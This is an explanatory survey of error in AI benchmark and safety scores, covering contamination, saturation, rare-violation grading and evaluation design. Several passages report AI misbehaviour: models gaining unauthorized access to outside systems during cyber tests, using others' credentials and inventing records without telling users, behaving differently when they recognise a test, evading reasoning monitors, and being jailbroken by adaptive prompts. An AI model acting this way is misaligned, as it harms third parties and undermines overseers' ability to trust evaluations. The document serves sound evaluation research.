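*The Frontier Must Grow* (2026) reports on a small language model trained on problems it had generated itself. Its score on the original exam rose after one round of training, but the researchers had selected that exam using the untrained model's answers. They then tested the model on a fresh exam of 2,340 programs, which they had not selected this way.

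| | Share answered correctly on the fresh exam |
|---|---|
| Before training | 8.3% |
| After one round | 8.7% |
| After two rounds | 13.8% |
| After three rounds | 16.7% |

The first round's gain was indistinguishable from zero. The success rate fell by 37 points on items the untrained model had answered correctly and rose by 4 points on items it had missed. These changes almost cancel because there were about 11 times as many missed items. An exam made up mostly of missed items would have shown the rise and hidden the fall. After three rounds, the gain was clearly above zero, at 8.4 points (95% interval 4.6 to 12.4).

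Filtering items against one model may also not work for the next model. *Gated Against One Model, Open to the Next* (2026) describes an attempt to remove legal multiple-choice questions that a model could answer from the options alone. The filtering continued until Anthropic's Haiku 4.5 scored 20.4% with the question hidden. GPT-5.6, which was not used in the filtering, scored 51.5% on the same items, also with the question hidden.

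Selecting hard items is reasonable for some purposes. In the grammar part of M-GATE, linguists wrote sentences about features that English lacks and kept those hardest for leading models. The best model's correlation with the correct judgments was only 0.36, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. This is good evidence that models still miss difficult errors, but it would be a poor estimate of how many errors they miss in ordinary writing, which Burkert and colleagues did not try to represent.

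Developers can also filter less strictly. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) explains that the exam's developers kept questions that some models answered correctly. The paper also warns that small changes in scores near zero are not strong evidence of progress.

### Items that enter training data

Once an item is public, it can enter the training data of later models. *Infini-gram mini* (2025) reports a search for benchmark items in DCLM-baseline, a large collection of web text for training. The search found contamination in 27.7% of MMLU items, 16.2% of MMLU-Pro items and 32.6% of items in ARC-Challenge, a science test. These figures give the share of items a model could have seen, but not how much its score rose as a result.

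Contamination is a sampling failure because the benchmark items are no longer typical of their kind for the contaminated model. *CoEval* (2026) measures the effect in a controlled experiment in which a small model memorized 200 public science questions.

| | Public questions | Fresh questions | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small model before memorizing | 62.5% | 53% | 9.5 points |
| Small model after memorizing | 100% | 74% | 26 points |
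| GPT-4o mini | 84.5% | 81% | 3.5 points |

The small model beat GPT-4o mini on the public questions but lost to it on the fresh ones. Memorizing accounts for about 16 points of the 26-point difference, because the same model had already done 9.5 points better on the public questions before it memorized them. The experiment made the model memorize every question, so ordinary contamination probably has a smaller effect. The effect also differs between models, and *Uncheatable Eval* (2026) cites evidence that inflated scores do not necessarily change a ranking.

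OpenAI looked for contamination on SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question versions of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash about each task for up to 15 turns. All three models could reproduce the original solution or exact details of the description for some tasks. GPT-5.2 also solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. The tests for one of these required a parameter that the description did not mention, and the model's reasoning referred to the software version that had introduced the parameter. The model's memory helped it pass this faulty test, so contamination raised a score that the over-strict test would otherwise have lowered. The audit doesn't show how many points contamination added to total scores.

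The surroundings of a weather station can change, for example when a town grows around it. Brohan and colleagues consider comparisons between urban and rural stations the most reliable way to estimate the effect of urban growth. Contamination of a benchmark can be estimated in a similar way, by comparing scores on public items with scores on fresh ones. The urban estimate depends heavily on which stations count as rural, and the contamination estimate depends on whether the fresh items are as hard as the public ones. However, placing a station affects neither the weather nor the town's growth, while a benchmark's popularity gives developers a reason to train models for it.

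### Saturation and retirement

A benchmark is saturated when the leading models score close to the highest level reached and it can no longer reliably distinguish them. By then its items are a poor sample for comparing those models, because nearly all of them are either easy for every leading model or faulty. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, measured saturation on 60 language benchmarks with the index:

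saturation = exp(−R²)

R is the gap between the best and fifth-best models divided by the standard error of that gap. An index of at least 0.7 counts as high, and 29 of the 60 benchmarks reached it.

That count depends heavily on the standard error. Akhtar and colleagues replaced the number of items with its square root to prevent very large benchmarks from dominating. Suppose a benchmark has 400 items and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 86%. Treating the 400 items as 20 gives a high index of 0.86, while using all 400 gives a low index of 0.05. When the researchers used the full number of items, the order of the benchmarks changed little, but only 18% stayed in the same one of five categories. The index is therefore better for ranking benchmarks than for counting how many are saturated.

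Older benchmarks tended to be more saturated, although this trend alone was not statistically significant. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43% had a high saturation index, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. Benchmarks with more items were less saturated, partly because more items reduce the standard error used in the index's formula. Saturation can mean that models have mastered the task or that developers have adapted them to a familiar test. New items of the same kind can help distinguish these explanations.

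Developers often replace saturated benchmarks with harder ones, which makes long-term trends difficult to measure. If they replace a test whenever models reach 90%, and models start at 40% on the new one, the average score on current tests may show no progress over a decade of rapid improvement. Climate scientists don't retire weather stations in response to warming, and when a station moves, they can adjust its record by comparing it with neighbouring stations. Evaluators can similarly link an old benchmark to a new one by running the same models on both before dropping the old one.

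### Fresh and secret tests

A secret test prevents developers from training on its items. In July 2026, NIST announced a voluntary programme that tests models on data their developers can't see. The first tasks, for models that process images and text, cover quantum science, genomics and public safety videos, according to PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance*. NIST warned that results on these few datasets may not predict performance across real-world uses. Secrecy reduces the sampling error from contamination but doesn't affect coverage error.

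Secret items can still become too easy as models improve. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between public and private benchmarks, but only four of the 60 were private, so they could easily have missed a real benefit. They also measured whether a benchmark can distinguish leading models, not whether its scores are inflated. Secrecy also prevents outsiders from checking the items for wrong answers.

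If developers write new items after a model's training has ended, the training data will not contain exact copies of them. A new item may still closely resemble an old one, so a recent publication date does not rule out contamination. The new items must also be as difficult as the old ones before anyone can attribute a drop in the score to contamination.

### The imagined population of items

Miller assumes that a benchmark's items are drawn at random from an infinite, unseen population of questions. This assumption gives generalized accuracy, G, a meaning and lets an evaluator calculate its standard error. It also lets the evaluator correct for clusters, compare models beyond the benchmark's own items, and work out how many items a new test needs.

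Loevinger objected that educational test items are not drawn from a population and that nobody can list the population, and the same objection applies to benchmarks. This is less of a problem for temperature records, because the ground between two stations has a temperature whether or not anyone measures it, whereas an unwritten question has no difficulty until somebody specifies how to write it.

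Kawano and colleagues avoid the assumption by treating the full set of tasks as the population. The only randomness then comes from which tasks the evaluator chooses to run, so the usual standard error is multiplied by √(1 − n/N), where n is the number of tasks run and N is the number in the full set.

| Random tasks tested | Standard error for the 500 tasks | Standard error for an unseen population |
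|---|---|---|
| 100 | 4.4 points | 4.9 points |
| 500 | 0 | 2.2 points |

The finite approach is easier to defend because it claims less, but it supports no conclusion about tasks outside the 500.

A reasonable reply to the objection is that stating the assumption lets researchers test part of it. If old items and new ones made by the same procedure belong to one population, a model should do about equally well on both. Researchers have checked this directly with rebuilt test sets and fresh exams, and the assumption has sometimes failed.

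An evaluator can also vary the assumed population. *How Sensitive Are LLM Leaderboard Claims to Hidden Model Selection?* (2026) reports an analysis that resampled MMLU's 57 subjects as whole blocks instead of resampling single questions. The paper states that this does not make the subjects a random sample of all knowledge. But if a model's lead disappears when the subjects vary, the claim that it is better depends on those particular subjects.

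Kawano and colleagues point out that graded items alone cannot validate an assumption about how they were selected, so testing the assumption requires new items or records of the selection. An assumption that passes the test with one model may still fail for the next, which may have seen the items in training.

*Aggregate Disambiguation Systems* (2026) recommends specifying a rule that generates tasks, instead of treating a list of benchmark tasks as a population. For example, a developer could publish a set of templates and the probabilities for choosing each template and the numbers that fill it. The items would then actually be drawn at random, and anyone could repeat the draw to get fresh ones. Coverage would still be uncertain, because the templates might not represent the work that people want a model to do.

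## The three errors in safety scores

Many safety scores are violation rates, which measure how often a model behaves harmfully, for example by giving dangerous instructions. Measurement, sampling and coverage error affect these rates too, but their relative importance changes when violations are rare. A small grading error can then be larger than the rate itself, and a test with hundreds of items may produce no violations. Item writers are often looking for failures, so the rate in the test may differ greatly from the rate in ordinary use. Someone deciding whether to release a model may also care more about the worst it could do than about its average behaviour.

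### Grading rare violations

Suppose 1% of a model's responses are violations, and the grader catches 90% of them but also flags 2% of the safe responses. The reported violation rate is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02, or about 2.9%, and more than two thirds of the flagged responses are safe. A model with a tenth as many violations would score 2.1%, so a tenfold improvement would lower the reported rate by only about a quarter.

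The usual correction for misgrading recovers the true 1%, but only if the evaluator knows the rate of false flags very accurately. If people check 500 safe responses and find that the grader flagged ten of them, the corrected violation rate has a standard error of at least 0.7 points, so when the estimate is 1%, the true rate could easily be zero. Reducing this part of the error to 0.1 points would require checking about 25,000 safe responses.

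Reviewing only the flagged responses takes less work. In 10,000 responses, the grader flags 288, of which 90 are violations, and human reviewers can discard the other 198. But the grader also passes 9,712 responses that include another ten violations, so the reviewed count is a minimum. Someone reading the passed responses at random would find about one violation per thousand.

*AILUMINATE* (Ghosh, Luger et al., 2025) describes how version 1.0 of AILuminate, the MLCommons safety benchmark, handles this problem. The benchmark sends chatbots prompts in 12 hazard categories, such as violent crime and self-harm, and a group of specialized language models classifies the responses as violations or not. The developers chose a way of combining these classifications that misses few violations but wrongly flags many acceptable responses.

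Ghosh and colleagues list three main sources of uncertainty: the choice of prompts, grading errors, and variation between responses to the same prompt. They call grading errors the largest source they had observed. They used the grader's two error rates to calculate upper and lower bounds for each score, and the range between them can span several grades. But they analysed grading errors in the most detail because they expected them to be large, so ranking them first is partly a judgment. Messing later analysed a small sample from the benchmark and found that most of the variance involved the judges, which supports the ranking.

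AILuminate bases most of its grades on the ratio of a system's violation rate to that of a reference, the worse of the two best-scoring small open models. Ghosh and colleagues are only partly right that false flags have much less influence on the grades because they affect the reference too. False flags add nearly the same amount to both rates, which would cancel in a difference but not in a ratio. The table uses the benchmark's grade boundaries, the invented grader from the example, and a reference with a true violation rate of 1%.

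| System's true rate | True ratio and grade | Reported rate | Reported ratio and grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 0.5, Very Good | 2.4% | 0.85, Good |
| 1% | 1.0, Good | 2.9% | 1.0, Good |
| 3% | 3.0, Poor | 4.6% | 1.6, Fair |

The highest grade, Excellent, requires a reported violation rate of at most 0.1%. With this grader, even a model that never commits a violation would have a reported rate of 2% and would not earn that grade.

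Some grading errors are software faults. *Safety Under Scaffolding* describes a trial in which the software left the answer options out of the prompts for questions designed to reveal social bias. Agents never chose "unknown", which was often the right answer, so bias appeared to have increased dramatically. The paper also found that using keywords to recognise refusals, instead of a language model judge, would have created, reversed or overstated four of its five exploratory findings.

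### What zero violations can rule out

If a model's violation rate is p, the chance of seeing no violations in n independent trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. The 95% upper limit is the rate at which this chance falls to 5%:

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

If a model shows no violations in 500 trials, its true violation rate could still be as high as 0.6%. Ruling out rates above 0.01% would take 30,000 trials without a violation. If the grader catches only 90% of violations, the upper limit for 500 trials rises to 0.67%.

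Small counts are also poor evidence that one model is safer than another. Suppose one model has no violations in 500 trials and another has three. If the two were equally safe and had three violations between them, all three would belong to the same model a quarter of the time.

Safety prompts are often variants of one another, such as the same request in different words, so they are not independent trials. If 500 prompts consist of 20 variants of each of 25 requests, and the variants always succeed or fail together, the test has only 25 independent trials and the limit is 11%. With a correlation of 0.2 between variants, the 500 prompts are equivalent to about 104 independent ones, and the limit is roughly 3%. The evaluator can't estimate this correlation from a test without violations, because every result is the same, and has to use results from other models that did fail.

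Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorized access to other organisations' systems during cybersecurity tests. All four tests came from one outside partner, where a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly isolated simulation to the internet. Thousands of correctly isolated tests would reveal little about what a model does after such a mistake.

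Anthropic's initial search of about 141,000 transcripts found three of the incidents but missed a set of transcripts that contained the fourth. A wider search of about 481 million transcripts found the same four and no others as severe. The rate was about one in 47,000 transcripts in the first search and one in 120 million in the second. Neither rate is the chance that a model with accidental internet access will misuse it, because estimating that would require the number of runs in which a model had such access.

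### How small rates add up

If each use has an independent chance p of a violation, the chance of at least one violation in k uses is 1 − (1 − p)^k.

| Violation rate | 100 uses | 10,000 uses | 1,000,000 uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6% | 45% | almost 100% | almost 100% |
| 0.01% | 1% | 63% | almost 100% |
| 0.0001% | 0.01% | 1% | 63% |

A model with no violations in 500 trials could have a violation rate of 0.6%. At that rate, there is a 95% chance of at least one violation in the next 500 uses.

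Real uses are not independent either. Suppose 1% of users keep raising a subject on which the model commits a violation 60% of the time, and nobody else sees one. The average rate is again 0.6%. Nearly all of those users would see a violation within a few uses, but a randomly chosen user has only a 1% chance of seeing one in 100 uses, instead of 45%. The expected total number of violations is the same.

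### When someone is looking for failures

An average over fixed prompts can greatly understate the risk from an attacker, who can choose the prompt and try again. If each attempt has an 8% chance of success, ten independent attempts have a 57% chance of at least one success. An attacker can gain much more by adapting the prompt to the model. Ghosh and colleagues report a preliminary study by the testing company PRISM Eval in which adaptation raised the effectiveness of prompts from 8% to 78% in fewer than five steps.

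Developers run similar searches themselves. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* describes AI agents that try to provoke misbehaviour by changing a task, watching how a model responds and adapting their next attempt. These agents have found models using other people's credentials and inventing replacement records without telling the user. Such findings prove that the behaviour can happen, but the share of attempts that succeed doesn't estimate the rate in ordinary use, because the agents deliberately seek out situations where the model fails.

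The 3/n limit doesn't apply to an unsuccessful search, since each attempt depends on the previous ones and the result depends on the searcher's skill. OpenAI turns some confirmed discoveries into fixed tests for later models. This is a sensible way to check whether a known fault has returned, but selecting tests this way can make a later model look safer by comparison.

### Harms and settings outside the test

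Missing tasks matter especially when violations are rare. If a model has a violation rate of 0.1% on tested uses and 5% of its uses are unlike anything in the test, its overall rate could be anywhere from about 0.1% to 5.1%, depending on the rate in the untested uses.

AILuminate 1.0 tests single prompts in American English. It leaves out longer conversations, social bias and expert attackers, among other things. Ryan's *Anthropic Warns AI Safety Scores Can Be Misleading* describes a November 2026 post in which Anthropic argues that a model may handle a first message well and still give harmful information by the fifth, after the user has gradually escalated. A score based only on single-message conversations provides no direct evidence about this.

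Anthropic also warns against using refusals alone as a measure of safety. A model that refuses every question about suicide would score perfectly on such a test but fail people who need help. Tests that include harmless requests can give high scores to models that refuse too little. One benchmark in *Safety Under Scaffolding* has 375 requests that a model should answer and 125 that it should refuse, so a model that answers everything scores 75%.

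That paper's main experiment tested whether safety scores still apply when software organises the model's work. Six models produced 60,112 scored responses across four benchmarks and four setups. The benchmarks covered social bias, common misconceptions, refusals, and sycophancy, which is agreeing with users to please them. The simplest setup gave the model each item directly. The other three let it use simple tools, let a second copy of the model criticise its draft, or had it divide the item into smaller questions and combine the answers.

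Tools and criticism each changed the average safety rate by less than one point. Dividing the items into smaller questions lowered it by 7.3 points (95% interval 6.4 to 8.1). Part of this drop may come from the changed format, because the smaller questions usually lacked the original multiple-choice options.

Some effects on individual models were much larger than the averages. Dividing the sycophancy items lowered Claude Opus 4.6's safety rate by 16.8 points but raised Llama 4's by 18.8. DeepSeek V3.2's rate on common misconceptions varied by 47.5 points between setups. A company that plans to use one of these setups therefore needs results for its own model in that setup.

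### Why one safety ranking is unreliable

A single ranking requires averaging over different harms, and models that do well on one may do badly on another. In *Safety Under Scaffolding*, this interaction between models and benchmarks accounted for about 58.8% of the random variance. That figure apparently excludes differences in average difficulty between benchmarks.

The combined score has a generalizability coefficient of 0.251, which is roughly the expected correlation between the models' combined scores on these benchmarks and setups and their combined scores on another set of the same size. A different set could therefore easily rank the models very differently, although the 95% interval, from 0 to 0.879, is also consistent with a fairly stable ranking. The calculation covered only five models because Gemini 3 Pro had no usable sycophancy results.

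Using 12 benchmarks and eight setups would raise the estimated coefficient only to 0.51. Other reasonable analyses gave coefficients between 0.00 and 0.58, all with intervals that included zero. *Safety Under Scaffolding* concludes that a single combined score is not a sound basis for deciding whether to deploy a model.

A perfectly reliable average could still be a poor guide to that decision. A model with violation rates of 0.1% for three harms and 3.7% for a fourth has the same average as a model with 1% for all four. If the fourth harm is helping someone build a weapon, few people would consider the two models equally safe.

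### When a model recognises a test

A model that recognises a test may behave differently than it would in use. Let r be the share of test items on which this happens, v₁ the violation rate on those items, and v₀ the rate on the others:

Test rate = r·v₁ + (1 − r)·v₀

If r is 80%, v₁ is 0.1% and v₀ is 2%, the test rate is 0.48%. If the model never suspects a test in real use, its rate there is 2%, more than four times as high. This is a coverage error, because the test contains too few situations that the model takes for real use.

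The formula also limits how far the test can understate the risk. Since v₁ can't be below zero, v₀ is at most the test rate divided by 1 − r. This limit assumes that the unrecognised items otherwise resemble real use. That may not be true if the situations most likely to make a model misbehave also look the most artificial.

cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, discusses an audit of Claude Mythos 5.2 that used readings of the model's internal states. In 43% of the transcripts, a judge concluded that awareness of being tested had shaped a substantive choice. If r is 43%, the rate in use is at most 1.75 times the test rate. Digital Today reports that GPT-5.2 recognised OpenAI's older tests 99.72% of the time. If it behaved differently whenever it recognised a test, the rate in use could be up to 357 times the test rate. Recognition doesn't always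 change behaviour, however, so the real difference could be much smaller. cheema criticises Anthropic for giving little or no estimate of the direction or size of the effect.

OpenAI's November 2026 system card, quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, says that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of recognising tests than GPT-6 Astra did. The two scored about the same on most alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. If the newer model recognised more of the tests, the similar scores are weaker evidence that the two behave similarly in use. According to Transformer, the outside evaluator Apollo Research had already concluded that GPT-6 Astra recognised being tested so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence either way.

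In October 2026, the independent evaluator METR raised a broader doubt in its review of Anthropic's claim that its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophic harm. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' capabilities were limited, but they were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They based the review only on Anthropic's internal report. Anthropic could veto publication, but the review appeared without redactions.

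A clean result is more reassuring when the methods were more likely to detect a problem if there was one. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that a model is seriously misaligned, and the methods never raise a false alarm. A clean result lowers that chance to about 0.6% if the methods would detect the misalignment 95% of the time, but only to about 5% if they would detect it half the time.

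The developers acknowledge much of this. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) lists as a limitation that models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. Its case for low risk also relies on safeguards against harm and on evidence that the models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities.

OpenAI replies that recognizing a test can make a model look worse as well as better. It studied models that often reason about how a grader will judge them, and found that they respected warnings more often in real use than in comparable tests. Models with better test scores also tended to do better in real use. This supports using the tests to compare models, at least on respect for warnings, even though the tests understated the absolute rates.

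OpenAI also has a new model continue real conversations to predict how it will behave after release. Digital Today reports that only one prediction was wrong by a factor of ten or more. Smaller errors can still matter for rare violations. If the predicted rate is 0.01% and the true rate is 0.05%, a million uses would produce about 500 violations instead of the predicted 100. The model can also detect that a conversation isn't real from inconsistencies in simulated tool responses.

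Monitoring actual use avoids the need to imitate it realistically, but monitors can miss violations, and rare violations may take a long time to appear. The GPT-6.2 system card reports that in some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra evaded monitors of its written reasoning better than GPT-6 Astra did.

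## Combining the errors in averages and published intervals

Developers often summarise a model by averaging its scores on several benchmarks. Independent errors in the scores partly cancel in the average, but shared errors do not. Anyone who combines the errors of a single score, or compares two published scores, also needs to know which errors are shared.

### Averages over several benchmarks

If benchmark i has weight w_i and its score has an error e_i, the variance of the error in the weighted average is:

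Var(Σ w_i e_i) = Σ w_i² Var(e_i) + 2 Σ w_i w_j Cov(e_i, e_j)

The first sum adds the separate errors. The second covers each pair of different benchmarks once and is zero if their errors are independent.

Suppose ten benchmarks have equal weights and independent errors of 2 points. The variance of the average is 10 × 0.1² × 2², or 0.4, so its standard error is 0.63 points. If a further error of 2 points raises or lowers all ten scores together, it adds 4 to the variance of the average. The standard error becomes √4.4, or 2.1 points.

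| Benchmarks in the average | Standard error, independent errors only | Standard error with the shared error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0 | 2.8 |
| 10 | 0.63 | 2.1 |
| 100 | 0.20 | 2.0 |

Using the same judge for several benchmarks can cause a shared error. If the judge grades only four of the ten benchmarks, its 2-point error shifts the average by 0.8 points, and the standard error is 1.0. Using the same test setup can also cause a shared error, for example when an API cuts off long answers on every benchmark that needs them. Epoch AI points out that developers can optimise a model for specific benchmarks without improving it more generally. If they do this for all the popular ones, the average will overstate the model's performance on other tasks, however many of those benchmarks it includes.

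An evaluator can't detect a shared error from the ten scores alone, but can estimate part of it by having a second judge regrade the same answers and comparing the two averages.

Benchmarks, like items, can be treated as fixed or random. If a model's scores on ten benchmarks have a standard deviation of 15 points and the benchmarks are treated as a random sample of similar ones, the average score has a standard error of 15/√10, or 4.7 points, even when each score is exact. This error disappears if the conclusion concerns only those ten benchmarks.

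### How the Epoch Capabilities Index joins benchmarks

A plain average is hard to compare between models that took different benchmarks. The Epoch Capabilities Index instead puts models and benchmarks on a single scale. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method and apply it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks. They had 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the possible combinations. The formula is:

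score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability and D is the benchmark's difficulty. The slope, α, determines how quickly scores rise with capability. A model scores 50% when C equals D. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues give WinoGrande, a test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1.

On this scale, the original GPT-4 has a capability of 1.60 and GPT-5 at high reasoning effort has 2.65. On an invented benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts scores of 31% for GPT-4 and 79% for GPT-5. A third model that scored 60% on it would have a capability of about 2.2. Because some models were tested on both old and new benchmarks, the index can compare models that have no benchmark in common.

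The method estimates all the capabilities, difficulties and slopes together by minimising the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, plus a small penalty for extreme values. To set an error bar, Ho and colleagues shift one value until this total rises by 5%, a threshold that doesn't correspond to any fixed probability. In an ordinary fit of this size with independent errors, a rise of about 0.4% would mark a 95% interval, so bars based on 5% would be three to four times as wide as that interval. But the errors are probably not independent, since many scores come from outside sources with different test setups, so the bars could be too wide or too narrow.

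Splitting a benchmark in two also changes the index. Suppose a model's coding score implies a capability of 2.0 and its maths score implies 2.6. If the two benchmarks have similar slopes and influence on the fit, the estimate is about 2.3. If the maths benchmark is then split into algebra and geometry, and both halves imply 2.6, the estimate rises to about 2.4 without any new answers. This happens because the fit counts each benchmark score once, so the split doubles the weight of maths relative to coding. The split also makes the result look more certain if the two halves share errors that the analysis treats as independent.

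Ho and colleagues suggest using results on individual questions instead, so that such a split would make no difference. But MMLU's roughly 16,000 questions would then outnumber HumanEval's 164 by almost 100 to one, so someone would still have to decide how much each subject should count.

A single capability value also hides differences between skills. Claude models scored higher than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified and lower on GeoBench, which tests image understanding. For benchmarks with more than 25 scores, the predictions explained an average of 71% of the variance.

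Errors in the index also matter for claims about the speed of progress. Ho and colleagues built a method to detect when capabilities start rising at least twice as fast. In simulations without any acceleration, it falsely detected one 38% of the time on average. On the real data, it estimated that progress became 1.95 times as fast after April 2024, just below the twofold threshold. They recommend treating such a signal as a reason to investigate further.

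### General ability and other sources of variance

The Open LLM Leaderboard ranked openly available models by their average score on six benchmarks. In *AI Cartography*, Hardy, Reuel and colleagues (2026) analysed more than 4,000 of these models and divided the variance in scores among benchmarks, contributors (mainly the accounts that submitted the models), architectures (the underlying model families) and deployment types, such as chat models. The last column below leaves out differences in benchmark difficulty, which don't affect the ranking of models tested on all six.

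| Source | Share of all variance | Share without benchmark difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark difficulty | 43% | none |
| Contributor | 9% | 15% |
| Architecture | 4% | 7% |
| Deployment type | 2% | 3% |
| Interactions that involve the benchmark | 15% | 26% |
| Other interactions | 12% | 22% |
| Remaining variance | 15% | 26% |

The analysis gives no single percentage for general ability, and none of these rows represents it. Model size is linked to about 40% of the variance, but that figure includes differences in how much size helps on each benchmark and for each contributor. The average effect of size accounts for only 13.5% of the variance, or 26% when benchmark difficulty is excluded.

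A separate analysis of individual answers does support a strong general ability. Hardy and colleagues compared six statistical structures and preferred one with a general factor that affects every item and another factor for each benchmark. Ranking the models by the general factor gave a similar order to ranking them by leaderboard average, with a rank correlation of 0.86. Squaring the correlation suggests that the two rankings share about three quarters of their variance.

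The top of the ranking changed much more. About 90% of the models in the top tenth stayed there, but only one of the roughly 40 models in the top 1% did. Hardy and colleagues interpret this as evidence that the highest positions depend heavily on noise. Some of the change may come from their method, which also uses a model's size, contributor and deployment type to estimate its general ability. A small model with unusually good answers could lose its place because small models usually do worse.

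None of the six structures fully explained the correlations between results on different benchmarks. The remaining correlations could come from a tendency that lowers several scores at once, such as ignoring the required answer format. Treating the six benchmarks as independent would then understate the uncertainty in their average.

An average can also hide opposite effects. Models that used a chat template, which formats text as a conversation, did better on the factor specific to instruction following but worse, though less consistently, on the one specific to informal reasoning. These results cover one leaderboard of openly available models, and because the data are observational, they can't establish that the template caused either difference.

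### One score from start to finish

In an invented example, a model scores 72% on 200 independent items with five runs each. The items' success rates have a variance of 0.12, and the variance across runs of the same item averages 0.082.

The standard error from run variation is √(0.082/1,000), or 0.9 points. The standard error from the choice of items is √(0.12/200), or 2.4 points. These errors are independent, so the combined standard error is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.6 points.

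The grader accepts 97% of right answers and 5% of wrong ones. The usual correction for these errors gives (0.72 − 0.05)/(0.97 − 0.05), or 72.8%. Dividing by 0.92 also enlarges the random errors, to 1.0 point for runs and 2.7 for items, or 2.8 together. If people estimated the grader's two rates by checking 200 right answers and 100 wrong ones, uncertainty in the rates contributes a standard error of 1.2 points. The total standard error is then 3.1 points.

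Finally, suppose 30% of the target domain is missing from the benchmark. If the model would fail all the missing tasks, its performance over the whole domain is 0.7 × 72.8%, or about 51%. If it would succeed on all of them, the figure is about 81%.

| Errors taken into account | Estimate | Standard error (points) | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs | 72.0% | 0.9 | 70% to 74% |
| Runs and items | 72.0% | 2.6 | 67% to 77% |
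| Also the grader, with known rates | 72.8% | 2.8 | 67% to 78% |
| Also uncertainty in the grader's rates | 72.8% | 3.1 | 67% to 79% |
| Missing tasks only | none | none | 51% to 81% |
| Missing tasks and all the random errors | none | none | 47% to 85% |

The first four ranges are 95% intervals. The fifth contains only the bounds for missing tasks, and the last extends each bound by two standard errors. The standard error of each bound is 0.7 × 3.1, or 2.1 points, because the tested tasks make up 70% of the domain.

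Unlimited runs would reduce the total standard error only from 3.1 to 2.9 points, while doubling the number of items would reduce it to 2.3.

### Why the bounds do not add in quadrature

Adding errors in quadrature means taking the square root of the sum of their squares, which is correct for independent random errors with known standard deviations. The bounds for missing tasks have no standard deviation, because nothing in the data makes one value between them more likely than another. Their midpoint, 66%, comes only from assuming a 50% success rate on the missing tasks.

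Suppose an evaluator nevertheless treats the bounds as 66% ± 15 points and combines this with the random margin of ±4.2 points to get √(15² + 4.2²), or ±15.6 points. The random error then extends each end of the range by 0.6 points instead of 4.2. If the model would fail all the missing tasks, this range would include its true performance only about 61% of the time.

The error from missing regions in a temperature record can go into such a sum because complete reanalysis maps provide its standard deviation. A benchmark evaluator can get a standard deviation for missing tasks by testing a random sample of them. If the model succeeds on 12 of 20, with reliable human grading, the estimate for the whole domain is 0.7 × 72.8% + 0.3 × 60%, or 69%. The sample contributes an error of 3.3 points and the original test contributes 2.1. Both errors are now random, so adding them in quadrature gives 3.9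 points and an interval of about 61% to 77%.

### What a good report states

*ExpertCrowd-SWE* (Vrdoljak, Singh and colleagues, 2026) reports separate intervals for a benchmark of 100 software tasks. Engineers wrote the tasks for codebases they knew, and each of seven models attempted every task five times. The task-sampling interval estimates how much a score would change with another equally reasonable set of tasks. The run-to-run interval covers only variation between runs on the same tasks. The last column below roughly estimates the run-to-run interval from the published average spread of run scores within each task.

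| Model | Score | Task-sampling interval | Run-to-run interval | Estimate from spread within tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 67.3% | ±4.7 | ±1.9 | ±1.2 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 63.7% | ±5.5 | ±1.5 | ±0.6 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 46.5% | ±3.7 | ±0.4 | ±1.5 |

The paired comparison of Opus and Astra, which allows for the choice of tasks, puts Opus between 1.4 points behind and 9.7 points ahead. Vrdoljak and colleagues rightly call the two models statistically tied and show the task-sampling interval on the public leaderboard. Someone who saw only the run-to-run intervals, which don't overlap, could conclude that Opus is clearly better.

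The published run-to-run intervals are unreliable because each depends on the spread of only five total scores. Fable's scores varied most within tasks, but its run-to-run interval is by far the narrowest, probably by luck. Fable's interval in the last column is the widest of the three.

Details about excluded runs can matter as much as the intervals. Vrdoljak and colleagues excluded runs that reached the limit on steps or output length and repeated them, including 27 by Opus and none by Astra. Counting those 27 as complete failures would lower Opus's score to about 64%, almost equal to Astra's. This is an extreme case, since the runs could have earned partial credit, but readers can calculate it only because the paper reports how many runs were excluded.

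The paper also describes how the team checked the graders. For example, the grader had to accept alternative correct solutions supplied for 35 tasks. The paper doesn't give the share of models' right and wrong answers that the graders accept, so readers can't correct the scores for grading errors. Vrdoljak and colleagues plan to have an independent judge check a sample of runs and to publish how often it disagrees. They also state that the results don't rank coding products and that they chose the final tasks because they were difficult for current models. The task-sampling interval therefore applies to other tasks chosen in a similar way, not to ordinary software work.

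Official guidance covers much of the same information. NIST's draft on automated benchmark evaluations ends with practices for analysing and reporting results. NIST intends these practices to be voluntary and invited comments until 31 March 2026.

In July 2026, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science published *Best Practice*, a guide for outside evaluators. The network has ten members, including the United States, the European Union and Japan. The guide recommends that evaluators state what a test covers and leaves out, compare automated grades with human judgments on a representative sample, and use power analysis to estimate how many items a test needs to detect a given difference. It also recommends that evaluators who revise prompts or scoring rules during a test record each change, the reason for it and its effect. The guide excludes the interpretation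 of results, so evaluators who follow it will have much of the information for a calculation like the one above but no instructions for combining it.

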